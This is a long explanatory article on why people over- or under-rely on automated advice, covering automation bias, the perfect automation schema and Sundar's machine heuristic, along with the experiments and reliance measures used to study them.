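# Belief in machine infallibility: the perfect automation schema, the machine heuristic and deference to automated advice

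## Deference to machines and how it is measured

Belief in machine infallibility is the expectation that computers and other automated systems are objective, consistent and nearly free of error. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have proposed it as one reason people follow automated advice they could have seen was wrong. Much of the early work concerned cockpits and military equipment. The same question now arises with AI systems that suggest a diagnosis, a loan decision or a piece of code.

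In a typical experiment, a student sees a photograph of terrain for about three quarters of a second. The photograph may contain one soldier in camouflage. A computer routine called the "contrast detector" then displays the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The student takes as long as they like to answer whether a soldier was there, and rates their confidence. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe about 200 such trials per person, with a detector that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the group.

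Suppose the detector shows "absent" and the student answers "absent", but a soldier was there. The student may have deferred to the detector or may have failed to see the soldier. Researchers cannot tell which from one trial, so most of their measures are designed to separate the two possibilities over many trials.

### Bias, error, reliance and trust

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term automation bias. In a 1996 chapter, they defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person uses the machine's output as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of searching and checking for themselves, and makes errors as a result.

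*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. In the first study, 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although Skitka had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not.

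Accidents are harder to classify. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of a navigational beacon's code into the flight computer. The first match the computer listed was a beacon at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The crew selected it, the aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá, and shortly afterwards it hit a mountain. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the selection to an overlearned habit, so belief in the computer may have had little to do with it, even though it looks like a commission error.

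Over-reliance means following automated advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have given a better result. Older papers use the terms misuse and disuse, from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology. Over-reliance is broader than automation bias in one respect, because it includes cases where a person searches carefully, finds nothing that contradicts the advice, and still follows a wrong answer.

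Trust is an attitude that people report, usually on a questionnaire, whereas reliance is what they do with the advice. A person can have one without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone in a hurry may use a tool they distrust, and an accountant may think highly of her software and still check its totals, so a high trust score is weak evidence of over-reliance.

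### Three proposed causes

Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes of automation bias in the same chapter, and Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework on them.

One explanation, the effort account, is that people rely on an aid's answer because it spares them the work of gathering and weighing evidence. In the extreme case, they adopt the aid's decision at once. Perhaps more often, they look at some of the evidence but give the aid's answer more weight than it deserves.

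According to the authority hypothesis, people follow automation because they believe it is more reliable than themselves or other people. Dzindolet and colleagues add that this comparison matters more than a person's opinion of the machine alone. Someone who thinks an aid is excellent will still ignore it if they think they are more reliable.

The remaining proposal is diffused responsibility. People often work less hard in groups than alone, since the result no longer depends on any one of them, and a person paired with a machine may treat it as a teammate.

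The main alternative to the authority hypothesis is that people defer to machines to save effort. In principle, the two hypotheses make different predictions. If people only want to save effort, the source of a ready answer should matter little, and Dzindolet and colleagues did expect people to rely on a human helper's decisions in the same way. If machines have a special authority, identical advice should carry more weight when people think it comes from a computer.

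The causes of deference are hard to separate within a single experiment. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who made more errors of both kinds tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate, which fits the authority hypothesis, but they also tended to agree that it let them off-load responsibility. The correlations ran from .44 to .66 in a group of 39. The students filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. In another of her studies, adding a second crew member changed neither omission nor commission errors. This is some evidence against a large effect of sharing responsibility with another person, but the study did not test sharing it with a machine.

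### The usual measures

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of a person's decisions that match the aid's. But two competent judges will often agree even if neither influences the other, so agreement alone doesn't show deference. Most researchers therefore now ask for an answer before the advice and another after it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) use the two answers to compute a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the aid's answer.

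Switching to the system's answer can correct a mistake or introduce one, so He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also use two measures that account for who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of trials on which the person switched, out of those where the person started wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of trials on which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person started right and the system was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

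When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved. If $A$ is the first estimate, $R$ the recommendation and $B$ the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{B - A}{R - A}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who first guesses that a flight distance is 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km and settles on 450 km, which gives a weight of 0.5. People occasionally overshoot the advice, and researchers commonly set the resulting weights above 1 to 1.

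Studies of this kind typically find a mean of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which means that people favour their own judgement. The mean is the same whether everybody moves 30% of the way towards the advice or three people in ten adopt it outright and the rest ignore it, but only in the second case does anyone defer completely. People's expectations of an adviser also affect how much they use the advice, at least for advisers in general. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

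Another approach compares a person's error rate when the aid is wrong with their error rate when it is right. Dzindolet and colleagues found rates of .27 and .13 in the soldier task and concluded that people were more prone to misuse the detector than to disuse it. The gap suggests that the detector influenced people, because someone who ignored it would err about equally often in both cases, provided that its mistakes did not fall on the harder slides. But an aid that is usually right gives people far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If the same rates held for a detector with 90% accuracy, 200 slides would produce about 5 errors on the 20 slides where the detector was wrong and about 23 on the 180 where it was right. These figures are rough because the rates were derived from signal detection theory, not raw counts. The conclusion about misuse therefore holds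 for the error rate per slide but would not hold for the total number of errors with such a detector.

None of these measures shows whether the person looked for other evidence, which is central to the definition of automation bias. To find out, researchers have to record whether the person checked, for instance by opening the raw data, consulting the other instruments or trying an alternative. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer other routes than pilots who received none. Checking is probably the most direct sign of automation bias, but it requires a task with something to check, and the soldier task has nothing to check once the slide has gone. A person can also look at the right gauge and fail to take in what it shows.

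Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. They selected these from 729 results after searching two databases in 2025. Sixteen of the 22 experiments report plain accuracy. Thirteen report over-reliance, but only eight report under-reliance. Ten use relative AI reliance, and one uses weight of advice. Twenty collect answers both before and after the advice, at least in part.

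Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. About half of the experiments use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance. Ten experiments use the view behind the two relative measures, that a person who was already wrong before receiving the wrong advice has not relied on it. Two experiments use a third approach, based on whether the technology's influence on the decision did good or harm.

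The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were laypeople or crowd workers, often doing tasks outside their experience, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Researchers who try to make people engage more with the advice seldom measure whether people do so. Nearly all of these measures of reliance also assume that the right answer is known and that a person either accepts or rejects the advice. A language model's reply may be partly correct or may concern taste, and Raees and Papangelis found very little work on how to measure reliance in such cases.

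### Why following a machine can be correct

A made-up case shows how far the measures can diverge. A person choosing between two answers is right 80% of the time alone, and the aid is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, and the person cannot tell when the aid is wrong. Out of 100 trials, both are right on 72, only the aid is right on 18, only the person is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2.

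| What the person does when the aid disagrees | Total errors in 100 trials | Errors on the 10 trials where the aid is wrong | Errors on the 90 trials where the aid is right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always follows it | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

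Always following the aid halves the person's errors, but it also means that they err on all ten trials where the aid errs. A researcher who looked only at those ten trials would find total over-reliance, while one who looked only at overall accuracy would find a success. The amount of over-reliance also depends on how it is defined. The traditional definition counts all ten trials, while a narrower one counts only the eight on which the person gave up a right answer.

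General scepticism does not help this person. The aid is right in 18 of the 26 cases where the two disagree, so in any one of those cases following it is more likely to give the right answer. If the person resisted it in a random half of them, they would on average make four fewer errors where the aid is wrong and nine more where it is right. Their high expectation of the machine is correct here, and so is the deference that comes from it.

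If the person also has an accurate gauge that takes a second to read, all ten remaining errors become avoidable. The person's opinion of the aid may be just as accurate as before, but it is now a mistake to defer to the aid when the gauge contradicts it. How serious such a mistake is depends on how much time or effort checking would have taken. An experiment meant to show harm from belief in machines therefore has to give participants a way to detect the machine's errors, because a high error rate on the trials where the machine failed is not enough to show that harm.

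Skitka's flight simulation meets that condition. Students with the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for students without it, so the aid helped overall. On the 88 events where it worked properly they scored 83.03 against 71.85, which outweighed their losses on the other twelve. But they could have avoided those losses, because they had instruments in front of them that they knew to be accurate. After the session they estimated that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and only three of the 40 called it fully reliable. By then they had had the chance to see it fail, so their estimates may have been higher at the start.

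## The perfect automation schema

Before they have worked with an automated aid, people often expect it to make very few errors. In one of the soldier-detection experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues told half the students that they would see the contrast detector's decision on each of 200 slides before making their own, and told the other half that they would see a previous participant's decisions. The researchers warned both groups that their aid was not perfect. On average, the students predicted 14.19 errors from the detector and 46.17 from the previous participant, so they expected the machine to be right about 93% of the time and the person about 77%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

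Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, reported three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students tended to prefer their own judgement to that of any aid. They said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they under-relied on the automated aids more than on the human ones when making decisions. To explain this mismatch, Dzindolet and colleagues assumed that people have a "perfect automation" schema.

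### From high expectations to rejection

A schema is general knowledge about a kind of thing, which people use to fill in details they have not observed. Someone with a schema for restaurants expects a menu and a bill in a restaurant they have never visited, and would notice if either were missing. Similarly, a student who has never heard of a contrast detector can form an opinion of it from their beliefs about machines in general. If they believe that machines rarely make mistakes, they have a perfect automation schema.

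*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides the schema into two beliefs. High expectations is the belief that automated systems are nearly always right, and all-or-none thinking is the belief that a system either works perfectly or is broken.

According to the theory, a person starts out expecting the aid to make almost no errors, and so relies on it. Then the aid makes an error that the person can see, such as displaying "absent" after a slide on which the soldier was obvious. Because the error contradicts what the person expected, they notice and remember it, while the aid's right answers attract little attention. They decide that the aid is much worse than they thought and stop using it, even if it is still more accurate than they are. The same mistake by a fellow student would surprise them less, because people expect other people to make mistakes.

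The students' predictions show how this could reverse a preference. Suppose the detector and the previous participant each make 20 errors in 200 slides. That is about 6 more than the students expected from the detector and about 26 fewer than they expected from the previous participant. If people judge an adviser against their expectations, the human now looks better, although the two records are identical.

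Ordinary learning would not reverse the student's preference for the detector. A student who averaged their first estimate with the record would predict about 17 errors from the detector over the next 200 slides and about 33 from the person, and would still prefer the detector. The preference reverses only if the errors lower the student's opinion of the machine by more than averaging would.

All-or-none thinking could have this effect. Suppose that a student thinks there is a 90% chance that the detector works, in which case it is right 98% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is broken, in which case it is right half the time. The student then expects it to be right on about 93% of slides, close to the average prediction in the experiment. After a single error, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the detector is broken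 as

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.74$$

The student's expectation falls from 93% to about 63%, well below the 77% that students expected of a person. A student who had always expected the human adviser to be right about 77% of the time would hardly change that estimate after one error.

But five right answers from the detector would bring the expectation back up to about 94%. The distrust lasts only if the student overlooks the right answers or gives them too little weight, so the theory depends on its claim about attention. The soldier task makes right answers easy to overlook. Students who clearly saw a soldier know that "absent" is wrong, but if they missed the soldier, they can't tell that "present" is right. Without feedback, they could catch the detector's errors mostly on slides where they didn't need its help, and they couldn't see how much it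 would have helped on the others. In a 2000 experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, feedback about the detector's better record reduced under-reliance, which fits this account.

People also stop responding to alarms that have given false warnings, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. This supports the later steps of the sequence, from error to distrust to rejection. It is weak evidence for the schema itself, since even a person with no prior opinion of alarms would learn to ignore one that was usually wrong.

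### Perceived utility

Whether a person rejects an aid also depends on how good they think they are at the task. Dzindolet and colleagues use the term perceived utility for the result of comparing the two estimates. If $\hat r$ is the person's estimate of how often each is right, perceived utility is high when

$$\hat r_{\text{aid}} > \hat r_{\text{self}}$$

and low when the inequality runs the other way. Both estimates can be wrong. Before people have any experience of an aid, the high expectations described above tend to inflate their estimate of it. Dzindolet and colleagues call this the bias toward automation, which is easy to confuse with automation bias. Automation bias concerns how people use an answer, whereas the bias toward automation concerns how accurate they expect a machine to be. People also tend to overestimate themselves, as they do when they exaggerate their share of a group's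 work or the number of tasks they can finish in an afternoon.

The comparison can produce errors in either direction. A student who is right 80% of the time, and knows it, will follow a detector they believe is right 93% of the time, even if it is right only 70% of the time. Another student is also right 80% of the time but believes the figure is 95%. This student will reject a detector they believe is right 93% of the time, even if it is right 90% of the time, and so will under-rely on the machine without having lost any trust in it.

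Overconfidence of this kind could explain why students generally preferred their own answers. In one experiment, 23% of participants justified rejecting the aid by writing that they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. But overconfidence cannot explain why the machine fared worse than the human. A student who claims 95% accuracy for themselves has even more reason to reject a fellow student they rate at 77% than to reject the machine. Something else must have counted against the machine in particular, and the schema is one proposal for what it was.

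The comparison also helps explain why people do not always make more use of a more accurate aid. If a person thinks they are right 80% of the time, raising a detector's accuracy from 60% to 75% gives them no reason to switch to it. Dzindolet and colleagues cite as support a study by Lee and Moray, whose participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Their use of the automatic controls depended on how good they thought the controls were compared with themselves.

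Lee and Moray's participants also rarely switched between automatic and manual control within a session, even after part of the plant failed. If people abandon machines after visible errors, more participants should have switched. But the failures occurred under both kinds of control, so a participant who saw one had little reason to think manual control would be better. The study is therefore a weak test of that step in the theory.

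### Advice before and after the decision

The soldier experiments gave opposite results depending on when students saw the detector's decision. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001), 91 students viewed 226 slides with or without an aid. When students saw the detector's decision before answering, they over-relied on it more than they under-relied on it, with error rates of .27 and .13. The difference was statistically reliable, and the pattern held at every level of detector accuracy.

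In other experiments, the students saw the slide, answered and rated their confidence, and only then saw the detector's decision. After 200 slides, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. The students could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten trials picked at random, and chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's. Of the students told that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Moes and others, in which 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

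Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. People who see the machine's answer early can use it in place of their own search, and may never know what they would have decided alone. If the answer arrives after they have searched, they can only compare the aid with themselves, and they tend to favour themselves. The schema may add to this effect, because people who have already committed to an answer can treat each disagreement as a possible error by the machine.

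This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from comparing separate studies. The studies also measured different behaviour. One measured errors on each slide, while the others measured a single choice about payment. A better test would randomly assign people to see the advice early or late, then give both groups the same choice.

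A choice about payment also involves motives that have little to do with accuracy. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and the detector 90%. Over ten trials, choosing their own answers costs the student an average of 50 cents, and many people might give that up to feel they had earned their coupons. Some students gave this kind of reason, and one wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that self-reliance also gives people an illusion of control. In one experiment, students learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, and 71% of them explained their self-reliance by saying they would earn no more by switching. They were correct, so their choice does not count as under-reliance.

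However, the concern for fairness makes the mismatch harder to explain. Of the participants with a human aid, 24 (44%) wrote that they felt morally obliged to rely on themselves, compared with nine (17%) of those with an automated aid. If this feeling were the main reason for rejecting advice, students should have rejected the human more often than the machine.

The result for early advice is weak evidence for the schema for a different reason. Dzindolet and colleagues told students early in the task how reliable the detector was. Students who followed it despite knowing that it was right only 60% of the time probably did not think it was almost perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues themselves attribute this over-reliance to automation bias rather than high expectations. The case for the schema therefore depends mainly on the under-reliance that appeared when the advice came late.

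Rates of .27 and .13 also do not show that the students gave the detector too much weight, since even the best possible use of its advice would lead to more errors when it was wrong. Later researchers therefore use a stricter standard, comparing people with a statistical model that makes ideal use of both sources. Earlier studies had found that people with aids perform below this ideal when Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied people whose aids were right 93% of the time. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 participants who worked with and without a diagnostic aid, treats the usual shortfall as a sign of under-reliance. Its main finding is that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

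### Other explanations of the mismatch

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, list three errors that lead people to use automation badly. In a recognition error, the person does not realise they can choose between the automated and the manual option. In an appraisal error, they misjudge how useful one of the options is. In an action error, they knowingly choose the worse option.

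The schema is a theory of appraisal errors, because it concerns people's beliefs about the machine's accuracy. But the students in the payment experiment received the error counts before choosing. If they believed the counts, most of the 81% knowingly chose the option likely to pay less, which is an action error. The schema could still apply if a few memorable mistakes outweighed the counts in the students' minds. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to ask students how accurate they thought the detector was when they chose.

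One possible motive for an action error is rivalry. John Henry, in the American folk song, is a railway worker who races a steam drill, wins and dies of the effort. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, use the term John Henry effects for unwillingness to use automation because one is competing with it. They hypothesised that the effect would be stronger in people who had more invested in their own unaided performance. Such people might reject a machine more often than a human while still believing the machine is excellent, which would produce the same mismatch without any loss of trust. Unlike a person with the schema, who should rely on the machine until they see it make a mistake, a competitive person has a reason to refuse it from the beginning.

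The choice of human adviser may also have affected the results. The previous participant was presumably another student with no special skill who had seen each photograph for less than a second. The students' low opinion of that person may explain part of the gap between 14.19 and 46.17 errors. It would not explain why they expected the machine to be right 93% of the time after a warning that it was imperfect, but the experiment compared the machine with a novice rather than with people in general.

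A later study, *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often under-relied on both. Among those who did use advice, the ones who liked the automation better than the human shifted their reliance towards it in the first half of the task, but neither liking nor trust predicted reliance in the second half. The general preference for one's own judgement therefore appears in this task too. That preference is separate from the preference for human over automated aids, and it can be explained without a theory about machines.

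### How one belief could cause two opposite errors

The schema is meant to explain both why people follow machines too much and why they follow them too little. Researchers can test it only if they say in advance when each error should occur. Otherwise, they could use it to explain either result, and no experiment could count against it.

A person with the perfect automation schema would be expected to over-rely on an aid before its first visible error and under-rely on it afterwards. If people reject an aid just as often when they have never seen it fail, disappointment cannot be the cause. The schema also requires high initial expectations, which may not be true of every group or period. Dzindolet and colleagues note that Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry reported negative first expectations of automation in 1973. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, states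 that more recent research has contradicted the schema.

An error can weaken belief in a machine's perfection only if the person notices it. In a flight simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants relied on an automated monitor while doing two other tasks by hand. The monitor was consistently right 87.5% of the time for some participants and 56.25% of the time for others. Both groups over-relied on it. A monitor that fails 7 times in 16 should destroy any belief in its perfection, so the second group seems to contradict the theory. The usual reply is that busy people miss failures, and the over-reliance did disappear when participants had only the monitoring to do. That reply is fair only if researchers have separate evidence of what people noticed, such as participants' reports of how many failures they saw. Inferring that people missed the errors from their continued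 reliance on the machine would be circular, because missed errors are supposed to explain that reliance.

Comparing machine and human advisers tests the schema more directly. People should lose more trust in a machine than in a human adviser after identical errors, because they expected fewer errors from the machine. Equal losses would count against the schema, even if both were large. People who began with higher expectations of the machine should also lose more trust in it after the same errors. Dzindolet's group studied the effect of observed errors in experiments published in 2003.

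The wider framework is harder to test than the schema because it contains conflicting predictions about the effect of higher stakes. Dzindolet and colleagues first reason that larger rewards and penalties make people work harder and rely on themselves, which can lead to under-reliance on automation. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. Later they predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced under-reliance in their own experiments. Both predictions could be true under different conditions, but the framework doesn't specify them.

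The soldier experiments meet only some of the requirements for a test. They included a human adviser for comparison, and students predicted the number of errors before the task began, which comes close to measuring high expectations. But the average predictions don't show whether the students who expected the fewest errors were the ones who later rejected the detector. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred the schema from the mismatch between what students predicted and what they did, rather than measuring it directly, so the mismatch is not independent evidence that the schema exists. Researchers had no questionnaire for it until 2015, when *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* introduced one.

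## The machine heuristic

Communication researchers identified a similar belief while studying how people decide what to trust online. A news story might start with a news agency, appear on a newspaper's website and in a discussion group, and then reach the reader in a friend's email. The reader may not know which of these to treat as the source, and often has no easy way to check the story. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) argued that people in this position judge information partly by the technology that delivers it.

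The machine heuristic is the assumption that whatever a machine does is accurate, objective and unbiased. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State University, described it as one of several mental shortcuts and used it to explain how people judge a selection of news stories. Readers who think a computer chose the stories assume that the selection is "free from ideological bias". Researchers have since applied the idea to booking agents, content moderation and news written by AI.

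### From cue to judgement

MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, which are four kinds of affordance, or things a technology allows people to do. In Sundar's model, an affordance provides a cue, the cue brings a stored rule to mind, and the rule affects how people judge the quality of the content and therefore its credibility. For example, an online shop's invitation to chat with a customer-service agent is a cue that may remind a visitor of the rule that responsive companies give good service. The visitor then expects the shop's product information to be good too, before reading any of it.

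The machine heuristic comes under agency, which concerns who or what appears to be the source. For example, a reader who sees "stories selected by computer" on a news page might draw on the belief that machines are unbiased, and rate the selection as fairer than the same selection by an editor. The reader may not realize they used a rule. According to Sundar, people who use a heuristic automatically can seldom explain why they accepted a message, and say only that it felt credible.

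Sundar takes three requirements from earlier research on heuristics. The cue has to be in the person's mind when they make the judgement, the rule has to come to mind easily, and the rule has to be relevant to the judgement. For example, a belief that computers don't take sides is relevant to choosing political news, but it gives little reason to take a computer's advice on comforting a bereaved friend.

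A person can use a heuristic and still think carefully. Someone who believes that a program wrote an article may study every line and still read an ambiguous sentence as neutral, when they would have suspected bias if they thought a journalist had written it. The theory therefore combines parts of the authority hypothesis and the effort account. People use shortcuts to save effort, but this shortcut favours machines because of what people believe about machines.

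Sundar's main evidence in 2008 was an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories attributed to news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. As the stories were the same, the difference must have come from what participants thought about the source. But Sundar inferred the heuristic from these ratings, and wrote only that it was probably responsible. A low opinion of editors would have produced the same result. Participants liked stories most when they thought other users had chosen them, which Sundar attributes to a bandwagon heuristic, the rule that something other people like must be good.

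In *Rise of Machine Agency*, Sundar (2019) extended his approach to media that run on AI. He distinguished a feature's symbolic effects, which come from what it suggests to people, from its enabling effects, which come from what it lets them do. The machine heuristic is a symbolic effect, since a label can trigger it even if no machine was involved.

### The belief and the trigger

The heuristic affects a judgement only if the person holds the belief and something in the interface brings it to mind. Someone with great faith in machines won't apply it to an article they think a journalist wrote, and a person who lacks that faith may notice that a program wrote an article and think no better of it. Machine labels should therefore affect only some people, and a person may respond to one interface but not another. Waddell (2026), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*,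 similarly cautions that the influence of a heuristic varies with other conditions.

A simple regression model expresses the prediction:

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 H + b_3 (C \times H)$$

Here $C$ is 1 if people see a machine cue and 0 if they see a human one, and $H$ is the strength of a person's belief, with 0 meaning no belief. If the theory is right, $b_3$ is positive, because the machine cue raises ratings more as the belief gets stronger. The coefficient $b_2$ should be about zero, because a belief about machines shouldn't change how people rate a human.

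*Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) found this pattern in an experiment with 160 participants. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that they were recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant used a chat agent, either human or machine, to find and buy a plane ticket. The agent returned the flight details and asked for a credit card number, and participants then reported whether they intended to give it. Their responses to five statements about interacting with machines measured their belief in the heuristic.

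On average, participants were more willing to give the number to the machine than to the human. Those who believed more strongly in the heuristic were more willing than the others to give it to the machine, but no more willing to give it to the human. Among participants who didn't believe in the heuristic, the type of agent made no difference. This pattern is better evidence for the heuristic than an average preference for the machine, because people who were simply more trusting would also have been more willing to give the number to the human.

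However, Sundar and Kim didn't assign the belief at random. People who think that machines are secure may also have had more good experiences with automated booking, which could explain their answers. The experiment also measured stated intentions, and people may be more careful with their real card numbers. The belief it examined was that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Someone might trust a machine with private information because it doesn't gossip, without expecting its advice to be right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a cue and a belief can work together, but weaker evidence about deference to automated advice.

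Interviews give some idea of which interfaces trigger the heuristic. In *When the source is a bot*, a dozen participants used it to evaluate answers from Bing-Chat, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. The researchers did not observe it when participants evaluated Google's results, even though a machine ranks those too. They suggest this is because the chatbot writes its own answer, whereas participants scrolled through Google's results and chose which to open. One participant said it had never occurred to them to look at the chatbot's sources.

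This kind of evidence depends on how researchers classify what people say. Another participant trusted the chatbot because "This technology knows everything", which the researchers counted as an example of the machine heuristic. But the remark is about how much the chatbot knows, and someone could say the same of a professor without thinking professors are objective.

### Rigid machines

People also hold unfavourable beliefs about machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (2024), a study of content moderation, distinguishes a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. A person might trust moderation software to find every copy of a banned photograph but doubt that it can tell whether an insult between friends is a joke.

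The study found that trust in other people, fear of AI, political ideology and how heavily someone uses technology helped predict which of the two rules a person would apply. Users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. This suggests that some trust in machines comes from a low opinion of people, which would also fit the earlier result with news editors.

Both rules can come from the belief that a machine applies its instructions without exception. Such a machine cannot favour anyone, but it also cannot make allowances for unusual circumstances. Someone with an ordinary loan application might therefore prefer a machine to decide, while someone who missed payments during an illness might want a person. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* cites research in which people preferred a human for subjective tasks and moral decisions,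 and thought AI recommendations more competent for practical choices than for choices about pleasure.

In 2008, Sundar proposed that the machine heuristic competes with a social presence heuristic, which people use when a computer seems like someone they are talking to. He expected the machine heuristic to help with objective news and social presence to help with emotional content.

The negative rule makes the theory more realistic but also harder to disprove. Researchers can credit the positive rule when a machine label raises trust and the negative rule when it lowers trust. To test the theory, they have to say beforehand which rule a task should bring to mind, or measure which rule each person holds.

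### Measuring the belief

For years researchers had no standard questionnaire. *Are you aware of what you are watching* (2022), an experiment on video recommendations, measured trust in machines with three statements: that machines are more objective than people when performing a task, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions don't harm others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.56, below the usual minimum of 0.7. The low figure isn't surprising, since a person can think that machines are objective and still not want one to make ethical decisions.

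In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a scale in three studies with 1,129 participants. They define the heuristic as a mental shortcut that people apply to automated systems, and trace it to the assumption that machines perform better than people. This definition is broader than the 2008 rule about ideological bias.

Yang and Sundar first asked 270 people open-ended questions, then used the answers and their own definition to write possible items. A second group of 448 people rated the items. Yang and Sundar grouped the items using exploratory factor analysis, which looks for items that people tend to answer alike. They tested the grouping on another 411 people with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a structure proposed in advance fits new data. This produced a scale of seven items and six sets of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient,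 rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

The seven items reflect the belief, so a person who believes more strongly in machines should agree more with all seven. Yang and Sundar treat the six sets of labels as formative indicators, which means that the labels combine to form the belief. Researchers often construct socioeconomic status in the same way, from income, education and occupation. These need not rise and fall together, since a person can be well educated and poor.

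Similarly, someone can think that machines are efficient without thinking they are fair. Low agreement between the labels would therefore not show that the measure is bad, although low agreement between the seven items might. But without "fair", the remaining labels would describe a different belief.

Two people could therefore have equally strong beliefs for different reasons: one might think of machines as expert and the other as fair. They could give the same answers to the seven items and still disagree about whether to trust software with a diagnosis or a hiring decision. An overall score would not show this difference, so researchers who want to explain deference in a particular task may need the labels as well.

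Researchers often adapt the statements to the task. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, used seven statements about conversation, including "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs". Their alpha was 0.97, so each person tended to answer all seven in much the same way. The score is therefore consistent, but the statements probably overlap heavily, and the score is probably a poor measure of what people think of machines in other settings.

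### News with an AI byline

If readers think machines are objective, news should seem less biased when they believe a machine wrote it. In *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, Licenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies of how audiences respond to AI in journalism. For 28 of them, they could determine how credibility changed when a story came from AI instead of a journalist. Most of the 28 found no difference or one that appeared only under some conditions, and smaller numbers found that AI raised or lowered credibility. Of the 15 studies for which they could determine the effect on trust, most also found no difference or a conditional one, several found less trust in AI, and none found a clear increase.

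These results are evidence against a general preference for machine-written news, but the machine heuristic doesn't require one. Suppose an AI byline raises credibility ratings by 10 points among the 30% of readers who think machines are objective, lowers them by 10 points among the 30% who think machines are rigid, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is zero, even though the byline changes most readers' ratings.

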